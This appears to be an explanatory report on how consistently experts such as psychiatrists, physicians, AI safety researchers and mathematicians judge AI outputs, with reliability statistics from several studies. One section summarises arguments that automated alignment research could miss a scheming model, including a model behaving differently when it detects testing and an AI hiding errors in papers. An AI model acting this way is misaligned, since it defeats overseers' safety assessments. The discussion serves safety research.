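Experts should miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer, even if their workload stays the same. In Wolfe's experiment, the share of targets that people found fell by about a quarter, from 93% to 70%. The same proportional drop would take a lone expert from finding 30% of serious errors in long outputs to finding about 23%. This is the least certain of these forecasts because it applies a result about images to text. It would be wrong if experts, given equal time per output, found as large a share of the errors when 1% of outputs were faulty as when half were.

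## Psychiatrists and other clinicians rating AI health advice

Based on studies of journal and grant review, one expert's ratings of the overall quality of varied AI outputs should have a reliability of about 0.3, plausibly between 0.2 and 0.4. Mental health advice is a good test of this forecast because nobody can look up the right answer and bad advice can do serious harm.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

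Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages that a distressed person might send to a chatbot. The messages covered ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion, at three levels of severity and three of directness. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the rating scales and practising on other answers. Each then scored all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written them. They rated each answer on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using written descriptions of every level for each factor. This produced 8,640 scores.

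| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Mean score, rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
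| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The pooled single-rater ICC was 0.269, but the ICCs for the eight factors averaged 0.21. Pooling probably raises the figure because it treats each factor of each answer as a separate item. Raters then seem more reliable just because they agree that the answers generally scored higher on relevance than on clarity about a chatbot's limits.

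The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some topics than others. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance between each rater's score and the mean of the three. Scores of 3, 4 and 4 give a distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The average was 0.598 for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, although the average for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

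As with the Norwegian grant reviews, distances in points do not show how reliable the ratings were. An ICC for each topic would show this, but the published comparison uses only distances.

### What the negative alpha means

The psychiatrists agreed less than expected by chance on boundaries and disclaimers (alpha = −0.203). Three other factors also had alphas just below zero, but their confidence intervals included zero.

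Alpha compares how much scores for the same answer differ with how much two scores drawn at random from the whole pool differ. Suppose one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. Their scores for the same answer always differ, but two scores drawn at random differ only about half the time, because they often come from the same rater. Observed disagreement is therefore about twice the expected amount, which makes alpha about −1 even though the raters have not contradicted each other about which answers are better.

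Similarly, rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), while rater A mostly used 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4, which is close to C's overall rate, so A's score made almost no difference. Jafari and colleagues point to that 96% and write that when one rater scored an answer high, the others systematically scored it low. But the ICC for this factor was slightly positive, so the raters agreed a little about which answers were better.

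More than half of the variance on this factor comes from differences between the raters' average scores, judging by their means and the spread of their scores. At NeurIPS, reviewers' severity accounted for about 9% of the variance. Subtracting each psychiatrist's own average would probably raise the ICC from 0.087 to between 0.2 and 0.3, in line with the other factors. That would help a company rank the answers but not decide whether any of them was good enough.

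### Whether the disagreement was principled

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it could not. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer might drive them away. Rater C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied on boundaries if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

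Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters disagreed because they hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, not because of measurement error, and that more calibration would not remove the disagreement. Their argument is strongest for boundaries, where rater C described a rule and scored according to it.

The rubric was partly the cause of even that disagreement. Level 2 was for answers that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, and level 4 was for answers that clearly stated the chatbot's role and recommended professional care when needed. An answer that sends the user to a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI fits neither description. C seems to have based the rating on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. If the rubric had included separate items for the disclaimer and the referral, the two might have agreed on whether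 each was present and differed only on how much each one matters.

The evidence is weaker for the other seven factors. Only one rater held each outlook, so the study cannot separate the effect of an outlook from one person's scoring habits. The interviews also took place after the ratings, when a thoughtful person can find reasons for almost any score. If outlooks caused the differences in scores, a second safety-first psychiatrist should agree with A more than with C, and each rater should give similar scores a month later, but nobody tested either prediction.

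Experts can disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study by Jackson and others in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For one borderline diagnosis, they repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time.

On the printed rubric, a harm score of 5 means no foreseeable harm. But Jafari and colleagues take C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more harm than the other raters did, and they use this as evidence that C's ratings are coherent. If C followed the rubric, C thought the answers were safer than A did, even though A was the rater who put safety first.

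Psychiatrists also disagree about diagnoses. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric disorders, kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.28 for major depression, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. Either differences in principle or errors could cause that disagreement, so it doesn't show which of them makes clinicians disagree about AI health advice.

Some of the disagreement probably came from missing information. The psychiatrists saw only one invented message and one answer, with no patient history. Rater B said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists with the same principles can give different scores if they picture different patients.

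### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests AI answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart. OpenAI also had physicians judge whether particular answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, usually two for each case.

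The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They answered "yes" 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, and kappa is about 0.36. That is about twice the average of 0.17 for journal referees. Part of the agreement arises because some criteria are easier to meet than others, and for answers judged on the same criterion, kappa is about 0.25. OpenAI reported lower raw agreement, from 55% to 75%, possibly because it used a measure that gives the rarer verdict more weight.

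Differences in physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variance, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. But their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers that both physicians noticed. A kappa of 0.36 implies that these differences make up about a fifth of the total variance, leaving about 60% as case-specific disagreement.

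They also used labels that a separate group of physicians had given the questions. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but in only 13.4% when the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. This fits rater B's explanation better than the idea that experts differ most where their field is unsettled. But the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and they concern medical knowledge, not what a chatbot should do.

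OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer in a mental health conversation was desirable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on the share of answers they approved. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if they approved half the answers, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they approved 80%.

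OpenAI's successor test, HealthBench Professional, uses 525 tasks from clinicians' work. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), one physician writes each conversation and its rubric, a second reviews them, and a final adjudication resolves ambiguities. Each task ends up with one rubric, so a model's score doesn't show how much the physicians disagreed.

Physicians in the relevant specialty also answered the tasks themselves, with internet access and no time limit, and scored 42.7 out of 100 on consultations about patient care. The test deliberately includes many hard cases, and a busy doctor may leave out things that a rubric rewards. Even so, the low score suggests that physicians can differ a lot in what they consider a complete answer.

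### Higher agreement on the same subjects

Clinicians can agree when they judge chatbot conversations involving suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six experienced clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at varying risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

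They filled in a form with 30 items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. For each of five dimensions, the most serious fault recorded on the form determined the verdict. The rubric also settled the disagreement between raters A and C by classing a failure to tell users that they are talking to an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm.

The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and had trained together, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less. They also got feedback after every 30 conversations, but this doesn't explain their agreement, because alpha was already 0.81 on the first 30. The most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was a large one, with one clinician choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

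In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who was slowly becoming psychotic. A single group of four trained psychology students, not clinicians, rated the 449 replies. One scale measured how far the model recognized a clinical problem, from treating the user's fears as questions about technology (stage 1) to consistently treating them as symptoms (stage 4).

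| What the students rated | ICC, one rater |
|---|---|
| Stage of recognition | 0.82 |
| Factual education about technology | 0.62 |
| Recommendations | 0.59 |
| Psychological interpretation | 0.51 |
| Emotional support | 0.37 |
| Certainty of tone | 0.33 |
| Psychoeducation (general information about mental health) | 0.28 |

The high overall alpha is partly due to how widely the replies varied. Four models stayed at stage 1 for all 30 days, while others reached stage 4 within the first ten. For each of the four models that stayed at stage 1, alpha was close to zero or negative, even though the students agreed most on these replies.

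Range probably explains only part of the low agreement. The students also had to flag replies that told the user to stop the conversation and seek professional help, and alpha on this flag was only 0.17. Some students had counted any referral to a professional. Sterna and colleagues split the flag into two precise questions, and two coders answered them for 43 replies. Kappa was 0.90 on whether the model had told the user to cut down on or stop using chatbots, and 0.68 on whether it had recommended professional help. The coders may also have been more careful than the students, so the new wording may not explain all of the improvement.

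Narrow, observable criteria seem to help, but raters also need a rule for combining what they observe. The scale for certainty listed words to look for, such as "might" and "perhaps", yet agreement was poor. A long reply can be tentative in one paragraph and blunt in the next, and each student had to decide how to balance them. The clinicians rating conversations about suicide did not have to do this, because their verdict was based on the worst fault.

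Work on other subjects points the same way. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a company paper about AI answers on the news, two experts with detailed written standards reached an alpha of 0.83 on what type of source an answer cited, 0.72 on whether the answer was politically neutral, and 0.65 on which way it leaned. *RubricsTree* (2026) compares automated graders of health advice with a panel of six clinical experts. The ICC with the experts was 0.291 for a grader that gave overall scores and 0.876 for one that answered yes-or-no questions. These figures measure the graders' agreement with the experts, not the experts' agreement with each other.

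None of these studies randomly assigned experts to rate the same answers with and without a detailed rubric, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A rubric also doesn't guarantee a benefit. The three psychiatrists worked from written descriptions of every score, and HealthBench's physicians answered yes-or-no questions, many of which still required a value judgment.

Clinicians' agreement on a checklist also doesn't show that the checklist is right. A developer could train a chatbot to ask one direct question about suicide and give a hotline number, and clinicians would agree that it had done both, whether or not the conversation helped anyone. An AI judge can also apply such a checklist. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, GPT-4o reached an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. If companies automate the checks that experts agree on, experts will be left to judge the more disputed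 questions.

### How the journal forecast did

The forecast was reasonably accurate for broad judgments of quality. The predicted reliability of a single rater was between 0.2 and 0.4. Five of the eight factors in the psychiatrists' study were within that range, and the other three were lower. The predicted reliability for the average of three raters was between 0.43 and 0.67, and the same five factors fell in that range. The psychiatrists scored separate factors, not overall quality, but their scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, which suggests that they partly relied on a general impression. Borgohain and Mariathas report that clinicians in another medical test, MedHELM, had an ICC of 0.43, just above the predicted 0.2 to 0.4.

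The lowest figure comes from cancer research, not advice to patients. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 21 AI-written analyses of which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. The ICC for overall quality was −0.15, although their scores differed by an average of only 0.67 points on a seven-point scale. The analyses all followed the same brief and got similar scores, and an ICC estimate can fall below zero when outputs vary so little.

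The forecast reliability for outputs of similar quality was 0.1 to 0.2. With only 21 analyses, the margin of error is about plus or minus 0.4, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the forecast. The result does show that such a comparison can establish little. Yao and colleagues, who work for the company whose add-on they tested, found that it raised the scores the experts gave by 0.39 points, less than the typical gap between the two experts.

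The forecast was much too low for the clinicians who used the 30-item form and the students who used the staged scale. Agreement in both groups was well above 0.5, which would have proved the forecast wrong if they had been rating overall quality. They were answering narrower questions, so the journal figures still seem a fair guide to broad ratings. But a company that can turn "Is this good advice?" into questions about what the chatbot did should expect far better agreement than journals get.

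### Averaging incompatible standards

When experts hold different standards, their average score may correspond to a judgment none of them made. In 163 cases, psychiatrist A gave an answer a 4 on boundaries and psychiatrist C gave the same answer a 2. The average is 3, which neither psychiatrist chose and which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still mildly over-directive.

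The average also depends on which psychiatrists the company happens to hire. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists would give an answer a 4, as A did, and 40% would give it a 2, as C did. If the company approves answers that average at least 3, a random panel of three will approve this one about 65% of the time. A panel of 15 will approve it 79% of the time, and a very large panel almost always will. Adding raters makes the result more predictable only because a larger panel is more likely to reflect the majority view among psychiatrists. If 60% of psychiatrists in another country shared C's view, a very large panel there would almost always reject the same answer.

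Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging experts' ratings a policy choice. They recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start rating and keeping the ratings from each outlook separate. When experts disagree sharply, they suggest that the system behave more cautiously or send the case to a person. Goldfarb and colleagues take such disputes to a larger group and, if it cannot agree, hold a majority vote. A vote at least produces a verdict that some of the experts hold, but it discards the minority's reasons.

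One answer can sometimes meet different standards without a compromise. An answer that recommends professional help and says it comes from an AI could satisfy both A and C, since A did not object to disclaimers. B might object if the disclaimer made the answer so cold that the user left. The company could test this by measuring how often users leave after seeing a disclaimer, and it would learn more from that than from a fourth psychiatrist's score.

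## Researchers choosing between AI-written research proposals

Someone judging a research proposal has to guess what an experiment would find and decide whether the answer would matter. That should make proposals harder to judge than health advice, and the TASTE study by Baig and colleagues suggests it does. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model. Before discussing them, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better barely more often than chance.

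### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted these proposals, and added some more questions. For each of 45 questions, the model wrote 80 new proposals, and a series of AI filters with some human guidance cut the 80 to three. Each of the final 135 proposals was under 300 words.

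The judges had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them read the three proposals for each question and gave each an overall score from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then met in pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal. One reader of the post by Baig and colleagues on the forum LessWrong thought this was too little time for a considered opinion.

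Each question had two pairs of judges, and neither pair heard the other's discussion. Baig and colleagues counted how often a judge in one pair and a judge in the other preferred the same one of two proposals. They left out ties, so chance agreement is 50%. The table gives the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Judge's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
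| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| Any | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

If the judges' opinions follow a normal distribution, 53% agreement implies a single-judge reliability of about 0.09. The forecast from peer review was 0.1 to 0.2 for outputs of similar quality, which would give 53% to 56% agreement. That forecast applies here because one model wrote all the proposals and they had passed the same filters. The observed agreement is at the bottom of the range, but its margin of error is at least five percentage points either way, so the true reliability could be from zero to about 0.25.

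Judges who agree this little may still pick the better proposal more often than chance. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, each judge picks it with probability a, and the judges' errors are independent. Two judges then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53% would mean that each judge is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% would mean 80%.

### What discussion changed

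Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% to 68% after discussion when they counted only strongly confident judgments. Discussion alone left agreement at 49%, and the confidence filter alone gave 59%. The difference between 59% and 68% could easily be chance, since it compares only 70 judgments with 58.

Discussion did not appear to help when judges were less confident. Their agreement with the other pair fell from about 52% before discussion to 44% afterwards. That drop could also be due to chance, but it is consistent with the results from NIH grant panels, where discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them.

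Baig and colleagues point out that seven judges still had strong-confidence preferences after discussion, and that all seven agreed with the other pair more often on those than on their initial preferences overall. But one judge supplied 30 of these 58 strong-confidence preferences, and that judge's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. None of the other six supplied more than eight.

They also tested whether discussion does more than average out two people's errors. When they averaged each strongly confident judge's initial scores with the partner's, agreement was 57%, compared with 68% after discussion. But judges could also revise their confidence after discussion. One who learned of a serious flaw in a favourite proposal could change "strong" to "medium" and drop out of the 68% group, whereas the 57% figure includes every judge who was strongly confident at the start. Discussion may therefore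 have worked partly by showing judges when to be less sure.

### What filtering does

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one judge had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. To get enough pairs, they also compared proposals written for different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

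They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen judge on 77% of these pairs. Often no other judge had scored both proposals, so they took a score for each proposal from judges who had not discussed that proposal with the chosen judge, and compared the two scores. On the 50 pairs where another judge had scored both, agreement was 83%.

A filter like this can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose that two researchers agree 80% of the time on 10 clear pairs out of 100, and 50% of the time on the other 90. Their overall agreement is 53%, but a filter that keeps only the 10 clear pairs raises it to 80%. In the TASTE data, only 18 of the 285 comparisons made after discussion (6%) involved both strong confidence and a two-point gap between proposals for the same question.

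Dropping cases where experts are unsure is fine for a test of AI models, which only needs questions with dependable answers. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to act on a particular proposal. If an immunologist is only moderately sure about a trial design, the company can delay or ask someone else, but it still has to decide about that design.

The 77% may also be too high. Baig and colleagues tested the filters on the same judgments they used to estimate agreement, so some of the apparent gain may be luck. Two judges also supplied the preferred answer for 65 of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues later collected judgments on 24 more questions and found much lower agreement, though they generated the proposals slightly differently and used only four of the ten judges. They consider that batch lower quality because of its low agreement, but the low agreement could equally mean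 that their procedure doesn't reliably produce agreement.

The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. The study concluded that models judge proposals less well than researchers do. A LessWrong reader objected that the researchers had been able to discuss the proposals and the models had not. One of the study's authors agreed that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Nobody measured how well a single researcher would do on the 92 pairs without discussion.

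### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 summarize them, devise a list of causes and assign one main cause to each of 129 disagreements. The shares are therefore approximate. The last column gives the most promising remedy for each cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% | Running the experiment |
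| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Agreeing on the weights in advance |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Discussion |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Discussion |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | |

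Misreadings and not knowing about an earlier paper account for 26% of the disagreements, and discussion can correct both. If every pair had resolved all of these, and the same causes explain the same share of disagreement between pairs, agreement with the other pair could have risen from 53% to about 65%. Instead, it stayed at about 50%. Either the pairs fixed fewer of these errors than the labels suggest, or they also persuaded each other of new views that the other pair did not share.

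Discussion is less likely to resolve the 44% of disagreements that came from expectations or values. In one case, a researcher favoured a proposal as a simple first step that others could build on, while the partner thought it lacked novelty. Both explained their reasons, and neither changed their ranking. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers also weighed the same answer differently because their outlooks differed. When two researchers expect different results, they can share their evidence, but if nobody has run a similar experiment, one may persuade the other of the wrong answer.

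Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow specialties, which should help most when they would otherwise not know the earlier work. A company could also ask researchers for two numbers instead of one, the chance that the experiment will work and the value of the result if it does. Running the experiment would then let the company check the predicted chance and learn whose forecasts to trust.

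### Ideas and finished work

Researchers in another field also agreed little about ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 79 researchers reviewed ideas for studies of language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They rated the AI ideas more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human ideas.

"Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?" measured agreement by splitting each idea's reviewers into two groups, using one group's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters, and checking whether the other group placed those ideas the same way. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 66.0% in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024. The paper suggests that ideas are more subjective to judge without results.

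If each group had been a single reviewer, 56.1% would imply a reliability of about 0.12, below the 0.2 to 0.4 forecast for varied outputs. But the comparison covers at most 74 ideas, so the margin of error is about 12 points, wide enough to include the 65% that a reliability of 0.3 would give.

Expert graders agree more often about finished professional work. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), people from 44 occupations compared AI work products, such as reports and spreadsheets, with ones made by experienced people in the same job. Two graders agreed about 71% of the time, but they could call a tie, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the ones for TASTE. Still, unlike someone judging a proposal, a grader of finished work has results to check, such as whether a spreadsheet adds up.

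### Whether ratings predicted results

Agreement can't show whether the preferred ideas were better, so *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested ideas from the earlier study by having researchers carry them out. Each of 43 researchers was randomly assigned one idea. People had written 19 of these ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

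| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

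The first reviewers, who had no results to judge, often assumed that a method would work. The second group based much of their score on the results, and also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs. The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by about a point, although running an experiment doesn't make an idea less novel. Either the first reviewers had overrated the ideas' novelty, or poor results led the second group to score everything lower.

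This was a bias towards AI ideas, so adding more reviewers at the first stage would only have increased confidence in the wrong ranking. This is also one of the few cases in which researchers have checked expert ratings of AI proposals against later results. The final scores were also expert opinions, so the check wasn't perfect. People working on AI ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas, although reviewers judged that both groups had followed their ideas equally closely. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model and were about prompting language models, so the gap may differ for current systems and other subjects.

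It is less clear whether ratings can predict which ideas *within* each group will succeed. The correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement scores, it was −0.32 among AI ideas. With so few projects, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4. Even if an idea's promise completely determined the quality of the finished project, unreliable ratings at both stages would probably have kept the correlation to about 0.4. Si and colleagues therefore found no evidence that the ratings helped identify the better ideas within each group, but their study was too small to rule it out.

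Reviewers may have predicted poorly partly because they gave little weight to whether an idea was practical. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. In TASTE, the researchers tended to prefer the proposal that AI models rated as *less* likely to be finished on time. Baig and colleagues had told them not to worry much about whether a project fitted the fellowship, because its scope could be adjusted later. That is reasonable for brainstorming, but a company choosing which project to fund should ask about feasibility separately.

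Unreliable ratings can also make human and AI work look equally good. In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare the AI proposals with reworded human ones, and each kind won about half the time. But the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, and judges who choose almost at random will produce a tie whichever proposals are better. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two AI proposals in the fellowship's real selection process without telling the selectors, and nobody noticed that an AI system had written them. One ranked last and the other 37th of 74.

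### Alignment research that people cannot easily check

Bowkis and colleagues argue that judgments like these could undermine plans to automate alignment research. They consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next model is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. They argue that this plan could fail even if the first agents are not scheming.

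Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are dangerous because people systematically judge them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many of these dangerous tasks because nobody can safely test directly whether a powerful model would cause harm. Researchers instead have to test something else, such as whether a weaker model lies in an experiment, and then judge how far the result applies to the powerful one.

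Combining many pieces of evidence is also hard. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that a model is scheming and receives ten reassuring papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the papers would look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, even though every paper may have reported its own result correctly.

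In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and relativity persuaded them otherwise. But a developer that wrongly judged a powerful model to be safe might not be able to correct the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* also argues that automated alignment research may progress more slowly than research on making models more capable if alignment has fewer tasks whose outcomes people can safely observe.

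The TASTE results support part of this argument. Experienced researchers disagreed about how well techniques would generalize, a kind of judgment that safety assessments need. But low agreement shows noise, and Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about errors that reviewers share. The overrated AI ideas in the study by Si and colleagues are closer to that concern, though in that case people could find the error by running the experiments.

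Carlsmith was more hopeful a year earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, because much empirical alignment research resembles the normal science that people have judged well. The TASTE proposals were for this kind of empirical research, but agreement among the judges was still poor. This is only weak evidence against Carlsmith's view, because a plan is harder to judge than a completed experiment.

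Another reply is that people will trust AI-written research less if they know it contains hidden mistakes. A million AI papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This seems right when people know roughly how unreliable the papers are, but it is less reassuring when the papers share an unknown flaw, because readers won't know how much to discount them.

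Measurements could also replace some fuzzy judgments. Engineers who test autonomous machines record which situations they have tested and whether the machine behaved acceptably in each. Safety researchers could do the same for AI models and rely less on an expert's overall impression. But these records would not show whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments that could test their claims. In one, a team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would use AI to help find them. They also suggest using research that is complete, so the right answers are known, but too recent for a model to have seen in training.

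## Mathematicians and scientists checking answers that are right or wrong

A proof either establishes its theorem or doesn't, and two mathematicians who disagree about one can go through it line by line until they find the step they disagree on. Mathematicians checking proofs should therefore agree more than psychiatrists judging advice or researchers judging proposals, whose promise may not be known for years. They did agree more in First Proof, a test of AI systems on research mathematics. It is harder to tell how often experts who agree about a proof are also right.

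### How First Proof judged AI proofs

First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own work but not yet published, so an AI system can't look up the answers. For the first batch, in February 2026, the organisers released ten problems, let anyone try them for a week and then published the human solutions. They did not grade the attempts or verify how much human help the AI systems had. Participants discussed the answers in an online forum and reached an informal consensus. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that expert reviewers judged about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct. A majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent. The process for deciding which proofs were right was loose enough that the OpenAI count is only approximate.

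The second batch, in June, was a formal benchmark. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams had built the other three around publicly available models. One team lost a solution to a technical fault, which left 39 to grade.

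Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, refereed the solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it. Each referee therefore had about three or four solutions to read, with roughly half a day per solution. *BMJ* referees spent two hours on a paper. The editors used the referees' reports to give each solution one of four grades.

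| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The first two grades counted as a pass, so 17 solutions passed. Between them they solved seven of the ten problems.

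Two rules made the line between pass and fail unusually clear. A referee who found an error and couldn't decide between minor and major revisions had to ask whether a specialist could be trusted to fix it without anyone checking the correction. A correct, comprehensible proof had to be graded minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations. One solution that passed had adapted a published paper by the mathematician Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected that solution immediately. A pass in First Proof therefore means only that the mathematics is right or nearly right.

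Checking ChatGPT's ten solutions took far more resources than producing them. Producing them cost $117 in all, about $12 each, while two or three specialists spent around half a day checking each one.

### How often the referees agreed

The editors' summaries make every referee's recommendation clear for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees gave the same grade to 22 of these. They gave different grades to the other two, but did not disagree about whether either one passed. For two more solutions, both to a problem about lattices, the editors don't list every grade but say that all three referees found the proof correct and complete.

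The referees agreed on whether each of the 24 solutions passed, so the observed kappa is 1. With so few solutions, the true rate of split decisions could still be as high as about 12%. But if the referees had been only as reliable as experts rating overall quality, at about 0.3, with normally distributed opinions, they would have agreed on all 24 less than once in 10,000 attempts.

The true share of solutions with unanimous grades is probably a little lower than the 92% calculated from the summaries, because editors may be more likely to mention the individual grades when everyone agreed. If the referees disagreed on all 15 remaining solutions, the share would fall to 56%. The referees also worked in the same building. They were supposed to ask each other only for clarification, but the summary for one solution describes a debate about its grade.

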